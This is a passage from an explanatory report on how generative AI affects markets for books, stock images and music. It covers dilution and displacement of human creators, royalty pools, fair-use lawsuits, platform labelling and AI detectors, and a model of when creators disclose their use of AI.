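The data resemble the last column of the table more than the middle one, since the top-ranked books did not get worse. Books without AI text stayed about as numerous and as widely read as before, while AI books mostly filled the lower and middle ranks. By 2025, though, some AI books were used more than any had been in 2023. The sample ends with books from December 2025, and AI models have improved since, so AI books may eventually reach the top 200.

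### A shrinking gain for readers

Reimers and Waldfogel have several times revised their estimate of what readers gained, and each revision made AI look less beneficial or made the claim more cautious.

| Version | What it compares | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | books of 2023–25 with books of 2020–22 | +21% at actual numbers, +53% if releases triple |
| Summary of May 2026 | the same two periods | about +5% at actual numbers, about +10% if releases triple |
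| Revision of May 2026 | all books of a year with only its non-AI books | +0.4% in 2023, +3.3% in 2024, +7.2% in 2025 |
| Current | the contribution of AI books | "only modestly" |

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel described the gain as a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issues the study, gave the much smaller second set of figures. Both accounts compared the same two periods and found that readers would have lost 13 percent if the newer books had been no more numerous than the older ones, so the whole gain came from volume.

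In the May revision, the researchers used the detector to estimate what readers would lose if the AI books vanished and the others stayed. This avoids comparing two periods, which mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed between them, including established authors publishing more. The estimated loss for 2025 was between 3.2 and 9.8 percent, depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another. The current version replaces "quality" in the title with "usage", which fits the data better because ratings measure readership.

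Even the modest figure depends on generous assumptions. This kind of model assumes that readers know every book on offer and can skip the bad ones effortlessly, so an added book can't make them worse off. The comparison was therefore bound to show a gain, and only its size is informative. The calculation leaves out the time readers spend sorting through three times as many books. It also counts every AI book as an addition, although some authors would have written a book even if the tools hadn't existed.

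Authors can be worse off even when readers benefit. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that revenue per book has fallen since 2023.

### New authors in the top 500

AI books have fewer readers than other books mostly because of which authors use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight small categories, including romantasy, US travel and economics. An author's AI books received about 29 percent fewer ratings in 2025 than the same author's other books, while AI books overall received about 78 percent fewer than other books. New authors and those whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI. More than 40 percent of the books by authors who debuted in 2023 or later contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by returning authors.

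In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel also looked at who wrote the successful books. They took the 500 most-rated books released each month in those eight categories and grouped them by the month of each author's debut, allowing for the time since then. Authors who debuted after AI writing tools arrived produced fewer of these books than earlier groups had at the same stage, but many more books outside the top 500. Authors who debuted earlier have published more since 2024, while their output without AI has held steady. The May revision no longer includes the top-500 result.

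This doesn't prove that new writers now have worse odds, because the debut group has changed. It includes 36 authors who started in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 titles each. One of them had 456 titles, with 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 had no ratings.

Suppose 100 people debut in a month and ten of them reach the top 500. If 300 mass producers also debut and all fail, the group's success rate drops from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, even though each of the original 100 has the same chance as before. The group's average therefore doesn't measure a talented newcomer's odds.

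Mass producers don't explain the whole result, however, because Reimers and Waldfogel counted the total number of top-500 books from each debut group, and adding authors who all fail can't lower a total. One likely reason for the fall is that the top 500 has a fixed number of places. With more books competing, including more from established authors, a first novel that would once have ranked 450th might now rank 600th with just as many readers. Fewer talented people may also have started publishing, or readers may have found fewer of those who did. The last of these would be the harm to discovery that newcomers fear, but the ranking alone isn't enough to tell it apart from the other two.

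A better test would compare debut authors whose books contain no AI text with similar authors who debuted before 2023, and would count readers instead of places in a ranking. Up to 60 percent of recent debut authors' books would qualify. The comparison would also have to account for any change in the quality of human debuts, which ratings can't measure for books that nobody read.

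## Dilution and displacement in books, images and music

A novel can fall in the rankings without losing readers, so rankings alone can't show whether machine-made books take anything away from human ones. Sales figures are better evidence, but they can fall because of either dilution or displacement. Dilution is a fall in attention or revenue per work because the number of works grows faster than demand. Displacement means that human works lose sales or rank to machine-made ones, or that people never make them because of the competition.

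Dilution and displacement can each happen without the other. Suppose 100 human-written novels earn $1,000 each. If 100 machine-made novels arrive and earn $200 each from people who would otherwise have bought nothing, average earnings per novel fall to $600, but no human author earns less. If instead 20 of the human authors give up and 20 machine-made novels take their sales, the average stays at $1,000, but human authors' total income falls by a fifth.

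Music on Deezer comes close to the first case. Machine-made tracks have nearly doubled the number of new songs there, and most of those tracks are never played. The average new song must therefore get far fewer plays than before, even though human musicians have lost very little. Such an average doesn't show how newcomers are doing unless it is calculated separately for human and machine-made works.

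### Self-published novels on Amazon

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty and three colleagues, makes that split for self-published genre fiction on Amazon. The researchers sampled 14,419 e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, about 60 percent of them romances. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales and prices up to the end of June 2026. The sample excludes books that never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million, so it leaves out those that hardly anyone bought.

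Reimers and Waldfogel had tested only the first 1,000 words of each book. Chakrabarty and his colleagues ran whole novels, chapter by chapter, through a detector that divides a text into short passages and labels each one. A book with "no AI text" has no flagged passages, a book with "light" AI text has up to 25 percent flagged, and a book with "substantial" AI text has more. The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale.

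| AI text | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

A book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as a book with none. Books with more than 50 percent AI text did worse still, making up 15 percent of titles but 7.9 percent of sales.

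These are averages over more than three years, and AI books did much better towards the end. Books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while books with no AI text fell from nearly all sales to about 60 percent.

Much of the money went to a few hits. Before Amazon's cut, the top AI book brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in a year, and eight books under one author name brought in $1.7 million. Mass production looks less profitable. The researchers cite press reports of a writer known as Coral Hart, who released more than 200 romances under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, fewer than the top book alone.

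Most authors who tried AI did not start mass-producing books. Of 824 author names that released a book with substantial AI text, 385 went on to release another, and 287 of those published more per month than before. The last figure slightly overstates the increase, because it counts only authors who kept publishing, and a name with no earlier books in the sample can only show a rise.

### Did human authors earn less?

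In the study, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by a little over half. A good part of that fall would have occurred in a market with no AI, so dilution by AI-generated books does not explain all of it.

The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every book in it was new in the first quarter, but most were old by the thirteenth. Old books usually sell less. If 100 novels came out every quarter, and each earned $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one, average quarterly revenue per book would start at $1,000. In the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 novels would earn $220,000, or $169 each. The average would have fallen by 83 percent even though later novels sold as well as earlier ones had at the same age.

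The study's second measure avoids the problem by comparing books of different years over the same launch period. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight. Poor sales of AI books can't explain the declines among books with no AI text, so these declines are the study's best evidence of displacement.

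Science fiction is the only genre where revenue per book rose overall, by 4 percent, but fell for books with no AI text. Displacement without dilution would produce this pattern, but the genre makes up only about 3 percent of the sample, and 4 percent is a small change.

This still compares one year with another, and AI is not the only thing that changed. Launch revenue per book rose in all three groups in 2024, while AI books were multiplying, and only then fell below its 2023 level, so something else must move these averages a good deal from year to year.

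Among books with no AI text, revenue per book rose 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, while it fell in the other genres. AI reached that genre last and affected it least. The researchers argue that a general market slump would have hit it too. This is a fair argument against a slump, but it doesn't rule out a change in taste, because the figures would look the same if readers had simply moved from crime to fantasy. With eight genres and one clear exception, the data can't settle whether AI or changing taste explains the pattern.

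The group of books with no AI text also changes over time, because one flagged passage removes a novel from it. If successful authors began using AI for occasional scenes, the average of the remaining books would fall even if no author lost readers. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker-selling authors adopt AI more often. If those authors left the group, its average should have risen, and the true loss would be larger than the measured one.

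The results on bestseller ranks are weaker. Among new entrants to the "Top 25" of a genre, the share with substantial AI text rose from near zero to 31 percent. The researchers made these lists themselves by ranking the sampled books in each genre every week and keeping the top 25, so customers never see them. The lists excluded all books from before 2023 and nearly all traditionally published ones. The growth figures imply that the sample held only about 375 books at the end of the first quarter, or fewer than 50 per genre, so getting into the top 25 was easy then. By 2026 the sample held more than 14,000.

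The 31 percent shows that AI books can reach the upper part of the self-published market, but not that they do so more often than their share of new releases would predict, since that share was also rising. A comparison across genres and months has the same limitation. Books with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top places where AI books were rarest and about 63 percent where AI books were most common. Some of that difference is expected, because a list drawn from more AI books will contain more of them.

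Subscribers to Amazon's Kindle Unlimited pay a fixed fee and borrow from a shared catalogue. In genres where more books belong to the service, the lead in share of sales that books with no AI text had over books with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller, after adjusting for the month and for how common AI books were. One plausible reason is that subscribers who pick a dull book lose time but no money, so they have less reason to choose carefully. The comparison covers fewer than eight genres, because the researchers dropped those with a middling share of Kindle Unlimited books, and they don't treat it as proof that the subscription itself makes the difference.

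These findings seem to conflict with Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that books without AI text were about as widely read as before. Both results may be right, because Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings across every kind of e-book, while Chakrabarty's team measured revenue in a part of the market where readers get through many similar books and can easily swap one for another. Revenue in the sample of novels grew faster than copies sold, which means the average price rose, so price cuts don't explain the difference.

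Displacement among self-published novelists looks likely, but its size is unknown. The evidence comes from one store and relies on a private data set that outsiders can't check. A publisher supplied the data, and its industry would gain from proof of harm.

### A market with a control group

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest sites for stock images, the photographs and illustrations that businesses and journalists license instead of commissioning their own. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site did not accept AI images of real brands because it feared copyright trouble, so Goldberg and Lam had a part of the market that AI could not enter, which the book researchers lacked.

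Their starting point is a small model of how buyers search. Each artist decides whether to make an image by hand, make one with AI or stay out. Each buyer decides whether to search at all, looks at one image picked at random and buys it if it suits. A buyer searches if

$$\frac{m_N\rho_N + m_G\rho_G}{m_N+m_G} + \beta(m_N+m_G) > \varepsilon$$

Here *m* is the number of images, *ρ* is the chance that a buyer likes one enough to buy it, and the subscripts stand for non-AI (*N*) and generated (*G*) images. The first term is the average chance of finding something suitable. The second is the appeal of a large selection, which depends on *β*. Each buyer has a search cost, *ε*.

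An invented example shows how the same flood can enlarge a market or shrink it. Suppose 100 human images each have a 30 percent chance of suiting a buyer, and 100 AI images arrive that each have a 10 percent chance. The average chance falls from 0.30 to 0.20. If *β* is 0.0005, the left-hand side falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and some buyers stop searching, an effect economists call congestion. If *β* is 0.0015, the left-hand side rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and more buyers come. Either way, half of all searches land on an AI image, so human artists sell as much as before only if the number of buyers doubles.

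The model allows nearly any outcome, so Goldberg and Lam analyzed 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords, 395 of them brand names. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much each outcome changed under ordinary keywords such as "tennis ball" and subtracted the change under brand keywords such as "Starbucks", where AI images were forbidden. The subtraction removes the effect of site-wide changes, such as a fall in advertising budgets. The table gives the effect from the seventh month after the announcement, with the paper's logarithmic estimates converted into percentages.

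| Monthly outcome | All images | Non-AI images only |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Artists publishing | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sell | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

Sales grew much less than the number of images, so sales per image fell by roughly a third, which is dilution. Human artists also sold 32 percent fewer images in total, which is displacement. This was partly because they made fewer, but their sales fell further than their output, so the images they did put on sale were also less likely to sell.

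The fall began before the policy took effect. In the six months after the announcement, the number of non-AI images dropped by about 14 percent and the number of artists publishing them by about 16 percent. Artists were apparently reacting to the competition they expected. Some of them may not have quit, because the count includes only people who published non-AI images in a given month. A photographer who switched to an image generator would also count as a loss.

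Buyers did reasonably well. Goldberg and Lam measured image quality with a model trained on pre-AI sales to predict which images sell. By that measure, new images improved by less than half a point on an average of 49.4, though the model was only a fair predictor. Non-AI images improved by about a tenth of a point, probably because weaker artists left. The main measure of variety rose by about 6 percent, though the paper's introduction gives a range of 28 to 35 percent. Variety among non-AI images fell slightly.

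Output of non-AI images fell by about 25 percent under larger keywords and 13 percent under smaller ones, which received the bigger surge of AI images. Human artists also fared slightly better in pictures of people, although the total number of new images grew faster there. The site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in an image, and Goldberg and Lam suggest this may make human work harder for AI to replicate and help human artists stand out.

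The result most relevant to newcomers is that sales of human work became concentrated among fewer artists after AI arrived. Economists measure a market's concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding up the squares. Among human artists, the average keyword scored about 1,400, equivalent to seven equal sellers. AI raised the score by about 540 points, making it equivalent to about five. The remaining artists could be those already established on the site, whose past success, by some accounts, helps their images rank well in its search results. But the index would also rise if artists left at random, and Goldberg and Lam don't say who stayed.

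This evidence is stronger than the book study's, but it has gaps. Displaced artists may have moved to photographing branded goods, which would raise output in the control group and exaggerate the loss elsewhere. Goldberg and Lam tried to correct for this by comparing keywords with dissimilar images, and got much the same results. They also knew only whether an image had ever sold, and assumed that it sold in its first month. The data reflect the image generators of 2023 and 2024, which were much cruder than today's. The market was also unusually orderly, since people checked every upload, the site could ban artists who hid their use of AI, and all images cost the same. Even so, human artists lost a third of their sales, and they may fare worse on a site with no labels or reviewers.

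### The shared royalty pool

When a buyer picks an AI-generated stock image, at most one artist loses a sale. On a streaming service that divides a single royalty pool by share of streams, a machine-generated song can slightly reduce payments to every other artist, even if only bots play it.

The loss is easy to work out. If AI tracks get a share *a* of all streams, and the service refuses to pay for a fraction *f* of those because they are fraudulent, everyone else's income falls by

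$$\text{loss} = \frac{a(1-f)}{1-af}$$

If *a* is 2 percent, the middle of Deezer's range, and *f* is 85 percent, then 2 of every 100 streams are of AI tracks. The service throws out 1.7 of those 2, which leaves 0.3 AI streams among 98.3 paid ones. This reduces payments for other music by about 0.3 percent, or about $15 for a singer who would have earned $5,000 in a year.

The open letter "Say No To Suno", which Michigan Public describes, is right that AI tracks dilute the royalty pool, but for now the amounts are small on any service that catches the fraud. If the filter caught nothing, the same singer would lose $100. If AI songs ever reached 20 percent of sales, as AI novels have, and real people were playing them, the singer would lose $1,000.

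The formula also spreads the loss evenly over all musicians, which is unrealistic. A fan of a famous band won't replace it with an anonymous generated track, but someone playing an unfamiliar playlist while working might never notice that some of the songs were now generated. The musicians on such playlists could lose far more than 0.3 percent while everyone else loses nothing.

In 2024 Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. Most tracks fall below that threshold, and because they earn no recording royalties under the rule, dilution of the royalty pool can't reduce their payouts. The sum at stake for each is a few dollars a year. The rule also removes the reward for spreading bot plays thinly over thousands of machine-made songs, which helps artists above the threshold.

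Displacement matters more than dilution for songs near the 1,000-stream threshold. The threshold is measured in streams, so a smaller share of the royalty pool can't push a song below it, but losing listeners can. If a newcomer's song has 1,050 streams and loses 60 of them to machine-made songs, that 6 percent drop eliminates all of its income.

Some AI acts now have real audiences. Michigan Public reports that two of them, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, have reached the Billboard charts. Monet is an invented singer. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the words, uses Suno to turn them into songs, and has signed a record deal reportedly worth millions. Monet's place on the chart is one that another unknown singer doesn't get, but Jones is a newcomer too, so it is hard to say whether newcomers as a group have lost.

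### Market dilution in court

US judges have had to decide whether any of this counts as a legal harm. AI companies train their models on copyrighted works without permission and defend this as fair use, an exception to copyright. Courts weigh four factors, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the original work. The usual harm under that factor comes from a copy that replaces the original. Under the dilution theory, a model trained on novels also harms novelists by making it possible to flood the market with new novels, even if none of them copies anything.

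Judge Vince Chhabria put forward the dilution theory in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025. He thought it "can't be right" that such a use is fair merely because the competing works don't infringe, according to Bloomberg Industry Group's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026). Meta still won, because the authors had barely argued the point. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) wrote that any "meaningful evidence" of dilution would have kept their case going.

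In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided days earlier in the same district, Judge William Alsup had rejected the dilution theory. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use* quotes him comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce "an explosion of competing works". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because schoolchildren write far more slowly than language models. The US Copyright Office has sided with the dilution theory.

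The legal-research company ROSS trained a search engine on headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, from its rival Westlaw. In September 2026, a federal appeals court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use. The ruling has little bearing on dilution, because ROSS's system only found passages in existing judgments and did not generate new works.

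The biggest test of the dilution theory so far is the group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. The US government has sided with OpenAI and calls the theory "deeply flawed". ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, summarises the government's two objections. The first is that training a model and producing works with it are separate uses, so harm from the works shouldn't count against the training. The second is that a new work doesn't cause harm that copyright law recognises merely by belonging to the same genre as an old one. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that Authors Alliance, a writers' group, also opposes the theory, partly because a rule made for AI would be applied elsewhere too. Fifty-five other outside parties have filed briefs.

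Judge Eumi Lee in California is considering similar questions in music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

The book and image studies supply much of the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*, but authors would still have to show that copying their books caused the flood. A model trained only on old and licensed novels might have produced a similar one. Chakrabarty's team looked for evidence of copying by searching for rare phrases of five words or more, which appear in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the words in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 38 percent in the top 50 with none, and 19 percent in books that won or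 were nominated for major literary prizes. The difference between AI and human bestsellers is much smaller than the difference between bestsellers and prize books, so most of the overlap seems to come with the genre. The researchers say the overlap doesn't prove copying from any particular book.

Winning on this theory would do little for newcomers anyway. Damages and licence fees would go to people whose works were in the training data, which wouldn't include a first novel published next year. The researchers note that competition without copying isn't infringement, however much it hurts creators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that licence fees would mostly benefit old media companies, because they have published the most. The department has its own reasons for wanting OpenAI to win, but it is probably right on this point. Newcomers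 could still gain indirectly if fees made AI tools expensive enough to slow the flood.

### Debut authors and established ones

None of these studies shows whether the losses fall on newcomers. Goldberg and Lam count all human artists together. Chakrabarty and his colleagues separate "newly observed" authors from "existing" ones, but only among those who use AI. They classify authors by whether an earlier book is in their sample, so a novelist with ten books from before 2023 could count as new. Reimers and Waldfogel group authors by debut date, but the debut groups mix human writers with mass producers.

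The average loss could hide very different outcomes for established and new authors. Suppose a genre has 100 established authors who earn $10,000 a year each and 100 debut authors who earn $500 each. If AI books halve the debut authors' income and leave the others' unchanged, total human income in the genre falls by less than 3 percent, which any of the studies would report as a small effect.

The study that could settle this would start from the same kind of data as the novel sample, meaning daily sales and the full text of each book. It would need to reach back to about 2019, so as to include several years before AI writing tools spread. The researchers would pick out first books that contain no AI text and compare them with later books by established authors in the same genre and quarter. Writing *D* for the average result of the debut authors and *E* for that of the established ones,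 the extra loss to newcomers is

$$(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}) - (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}})$$

If first novels sell 30 percent fewer copies than they used to and other novels sell 10 percent fewer, the drop for first novels is 20 percentage points larger. A general fall in reading would affect both groups and cancel out in this comparison. The effect of changes specific to first novels, such as an increase in the number of hobby writers, would remain, so the researchers should also check whether the extra loss is larger in genres where AI books are more common.

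Average sales are a poor measure of discovery, since most first novels sell almost nothing in any year. Better measures would be how many debuts find, say, 500 buyers in their first 90 days, and how many of those authors have a second book that sells more copies than their first. The first count shows how many new authors get noticed, and the second gives some indication of whether they keep an audience.

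Such a study would need about 6,700 debuts from before the flood and as many from after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from, say, 5 percent to 4 percent in the share of debuts that reach 500 buyers. That is nearly the size of the whole sample of novels, which the researchers say was the most they could afford to run through the detector.

Pen names are also a problem, because an experienced author under a new name looks like a beginner. Amazon could solve this by matching names to the accounts it pays, and it could also run the study more easily than anyone else. For images, a rough answer may already be possible. Goldberg and Lam used each picture's serial number to work out when it was uploaded, so they could find the month in which each artist first appears in their data and see whether recent arrivals left sooner than established artists. Their sample covers only narrow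 keywords, so some apparent newcomers would have earlier work elsewhere on the site.

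## Telling human newcomers from machine output

Amazon could find first-time authors in its payment records, but it would still have to decide which of their books count as human work. Platforms already make such decisions every day. Their rules all classify a singer with a guitar as human and a thousand songs generated overnight as machine output, but they differ on many people whose work falls in between.

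### Hard cases

When a songwriter uses a synthetic voice, Deezer counts the song as AI-assisted and recommends it as usual. Spotify's main label is an "AI Persona" badge, which it announced in August 2026 and began applying in mid-September. Spotify describes the badge as "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". Its help page defines a persona as an AI-generated photorealistic human, so a cartoon portrait apparently doesn't count. By default, Spotify doesn't recommend music by these personas.

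Applying the two companies' rules to four kinds of uploader gives these results:

| Who uploads the music | Deezer's detector | Spotify's persona review |
|---|---|---|
| A songwriter who uses a synthetic voice, under their own name and photo | recommended | recommended |
| A poet who has Suno set the words to music, behind a lifelike invented singer | not recommended | not recommended |
| A shy producer who plays every note, behind a lifelike AI portrait | recommended | not recommended |
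| Someone with a thousand Suno songs, under their own name and photo | not recommended | recommended, unless a spam filter catches them |

Apple Music uses yet another criterion. According to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*, it is introducing labels for music in which AI played a material role. These would probably apply to the music of the songwriter with the synthetic voice.

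Spotify's reviewers have also had trouble with a separate badge, "Verified by Spotify", which marks real artists. Wieduwilt (2026), in *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists*, complains that the company verified an AI act called angelbaby but not ai.mogen, a voice clone that the musician Imogen Heap agreed to. The complaint about ai.mogen is weak, because it had 8,529 monthly listeners and Spotify normally looks for 10,000.

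Amazon counts a book as AI-assisted if the author used a tool for ideas but wrote the text. If the tool wrote the draft, the book is AI-generated, and the author has to tell Amazon so even after editing it, as Writeo's *Amazon Is Actually Enforcing Its AI Disclosure Rule Now* explains. A novelist who rewrites every sentence of a machine draft therefore has to disclose it, while one who asks a machine to polish every sentence of their own draft does not. Nobody could reliably tell the two books apart by reading them.

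Even an invented band has a person behind it, if only to run the software. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, reached nearly a million Spotify listeners within weeks, while a human artist often needs six months to a year to see any results, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025). The band's profile carried a made-up Billboard quote praising its music. A platform can object to this deception without deciding who counts as a creator.

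All these people are newcomers for the purposes of discovery. A first hearing is valuable because a person who does well may go on to make more and better work, whichever tools they use. Mass producers use up first hearings because they upload so much. A limit on how many works one person may publish would separate the two groups better than a rule about tools, although it would also have hard cases. Zou's video team, for example, now makes three to five videos a day, and Zou still checks each one and takes responsibility for it.

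### Hiding, removing and limiting

Excluding machine-made works from recommendations helps newcomers directly by freeing up the places where listeners first hear unknown songs. Spotify makes an exception for a persona's followers, who may still get its music in their recommendations. The company first reviews profiles above certain audience sizes, which keeps the number manageable and covers most of the profiles people visit. This makes it unlikely that an unknown human will get the badge by mistake, but invented singers with tiny audiences are also unlikely to get it, however many there are.

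Spotify uses a spam filter, and in October 2026 it reported that it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations that year, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Those tracks may still be on the service. Spotify separately reported removing more than 75 million tracks for serious or repeated violations, without giving a period. It had announced the same figure in September 2025 for the previous 12 months, so the two removal totals may overlap. By comparison, it has applied the persona badge to only thousands of profiles.

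The filter uses the tracks' metadata, upload patterns, listener feedback and other companies' AI detectors. Upload patterns are the safest of these signals for a newcomer, since someone with one single doesn't upload in bulk or post duplicates. Listener feedback is riskier. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Spotify looks at how often people skip a track. People also skip unfamiliar human music, especially if the service has played it to the wrong audience.

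Tidal, a smaller service, pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks. This removes the profit from bot plays but doesn't by itself free any places for newcomers.

Amazon's limit of three new books a day per account doesn't depend on a detector that could mistake a person for a machine. But it allows 1,095 books a year, and the romance writer who published more than 200 in a year under 21 names would have been well within it. A much lower limit would still not affect most newcomers. If a music service allowed each account one track a day, uploading the machine-made songs now reaching Deezer would take about 90,000 accounts. Distributors charge by subscription, so a limit per account would make a mass producer pay roughly by the song, while a beginner would pay the same as before. This would only work if distributors checked that one person wasn't opening hundreds of accounts.

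A ban is the strictest measure. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned machine-written answers in December 2022, partly because they had overwhelmed its moderators. A ban depends on detection just as much as exclusion does, and a wrongly accused person loses more under it.

### When the detector is wrong

Deezer receives about 95,000 tracks a day that its detector doesn't flag as machine-made. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, that would be 95 tracks a day, or about 35,000 a year. Deezer puts its own false-positive rate at under 1 in 10,000, which would be fewer than ten tracks a day and at most about 3,500 a year. Some of those tracks would belong to established musicians.

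Even a much worse filter than this would help newcomers as a group. In the earlier example, 50,000 human works and 50,000 machine-made ones competed for 50,000 first hearings, and only about 25,000 human works got one. A filter that caught every machine-made work but wrongly blocked a tenth of the human ones would raise that number to 45,000. The example assumes that machine-made works would compete on equal terms without a filter, but newcomers would still gain if that assumption were quite inaccurate.

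When a service mistakes a human musician's work for machine output and stops recommending it, the musician bears all the harm, and an unknown musician is harmed far more than a star. A star's fans still search for the name, play the songs they have saved and complain loudly, and the star's label can call the service. Strangers nearly always first hear an unknown singer through recommendations and playlists, so without them the singer's chance of being found falls almost to zero. Unknown singers may not even notice the mistake, because having no plays is normal for them.

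In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would take down AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. A human song that the detector has flagged by mistake gets no recommendations, so it may well get no streams and become eligible for removal. Deezer does show a tag on flagged tracks, so an attentive musician could notice the error and dispute it.

Appeals can repair some of this damage, but they come late. Early listeners matter most to a new song, and a correction after two months can't restore those it lost in its first weeks. Reviewers will also be sceptical. If a detector catches 99.8 percent of 90,000 machine-made tracks and wrongly flags 95 human ones, only about one flag in 950 is a mistake. People who appeal are more likely than others to have been wrongly flagged, but a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct flags will find that easy to forget.

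Deezer tags albums instead of single tracks to reduce errors. This probably helps established bands more than beginners, whose first release is often one song, which leaves the detector nothing else to compare. Checking several songs by the same person also helps less than it would if errors were independent, because the songs share a microphone, a voice and software effects, and whatever caused one wrong flag may cause another. With independent errors, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 songs would wrongly flag two songs by the same musician once in 100 million cases.

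Writers face a greater risk of being mistaken for machines. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites 2023 studies that found text detectors were often less than 80 percent accurate and worked unevenly across languages. Detectors have improved since, but one with a low average error rate can still have a high error rate for some groups, such as people writing in a second language.

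### What a label does to listeners

Listeners can't correct the detector's mistakes by ear. In the blind test in Ipsos's survey for Deezer, only 3 percent of people labelled all three songs correctly. Coin tosses would have succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, so either the AI songs misled people or many answered that they didn't know. This may hurt human musicians in particular, since a listener who thinks a human song sounds artificial won't defend it.

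In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents agreed that services should clearly label fully AI-generated music. LexisNexis reports that 45 percent wanted a way to filter it out and 40 percent said they would skip it. These are stated preferences, and many respondents may already have such songs in their libraries without knowing it.

Experiments outside music suggest that a label can change behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and others in which customers bought as readily from a chatbot as from a human salesperson, but bought much less once they learned it was a chatbot. Brüns and Meißner found that people reacted badly when brands revealed their use of generative AI, especially if it had replaced human work entirely. In a study of voice cloning, Schanke and colleagues found that disclosure didn't always reduce trust. So the songwriter with a synthetic voice might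 lose less from a label than someone whose whole song came from a generator, though none of these studies tested how people choose music.

Even if 40 percent of listeners did skip songs labelled as AI, newcomers wouldn't necessarily get the plays, because those listeners could go back to their favourite bands. A study of news labels by Sietsema and colleagues found that labelling some articles didn't make unlabelled false stories more credible. If music works the same way, AI labels on other songs won't make an unknown singer seem more human.

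A badge for real people would help more, but most newcomers can't get the one Spotify offers. The criteria for Verified by Spotify include at least 10,000 monthly listeners for three months in a row and 1,000 followers, with some exceptions for artists who are gaining momentum. By October 2026 the company had verified more than 300,000 artists, most of them independent. They include over 99 percent of the artists its listeners actively search for, but that figure leaves out singers whom listeners haven't heard of and so don't search for. Without a badge, a human singer with 50 listeners looks the same as an invented one, and listeners who learn to look for the badge may trust both less.

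### When honesty pays

Spotify and Amazon both ask creators to disclose their use of AI. Wu and colleagues analyse when a creator would do so. In their model a human-made work costs *c* to produce and has a quality of 1. An AI-made work costs a fraction *δ* of that and has quality *v*. The platform keeps a share *r* of revenue and detects AI with probability *β*. If the audience learns that a work is AI-made, it values the work at only a fraction *f*, which is different for each creator. A creator whom the platform catches hiding AI also loses trust, which multiplies the value by *k*, and pays a penalty *p*. The three options earn

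$$\text{human: } (1-r) - c$$

$$\text{hide AI: } (1-r)\left[\beta(fkv - p) + (1-\beta)v\right] - \delta c$$

$$\text{disclose AI: } (1-r)fv - \delta c$$

Wu and colleagues draw their charts with *k* at 0.8, *β* at 0.6, *r* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.5. The percentages below use those values and also assume that AI halves the cost and makes a work 20 percent better, and that creators' audiences are spread evenly between hating AI (*f* = 0) and not minding it at all (*f* = 1). Without a penalty, about 28 percent of creators work by hand, 49 percent use AI secretly and 23 percent admit to using it. Those who admit it have audiences that hardly mind. A penalty of about a quarter of what a human-made work brings in would end the concealment. About half of the concealers would go back to working by hand and the rest would disclose, leaving 54 percent of creators working by hand and 46 percent openly using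 AI.

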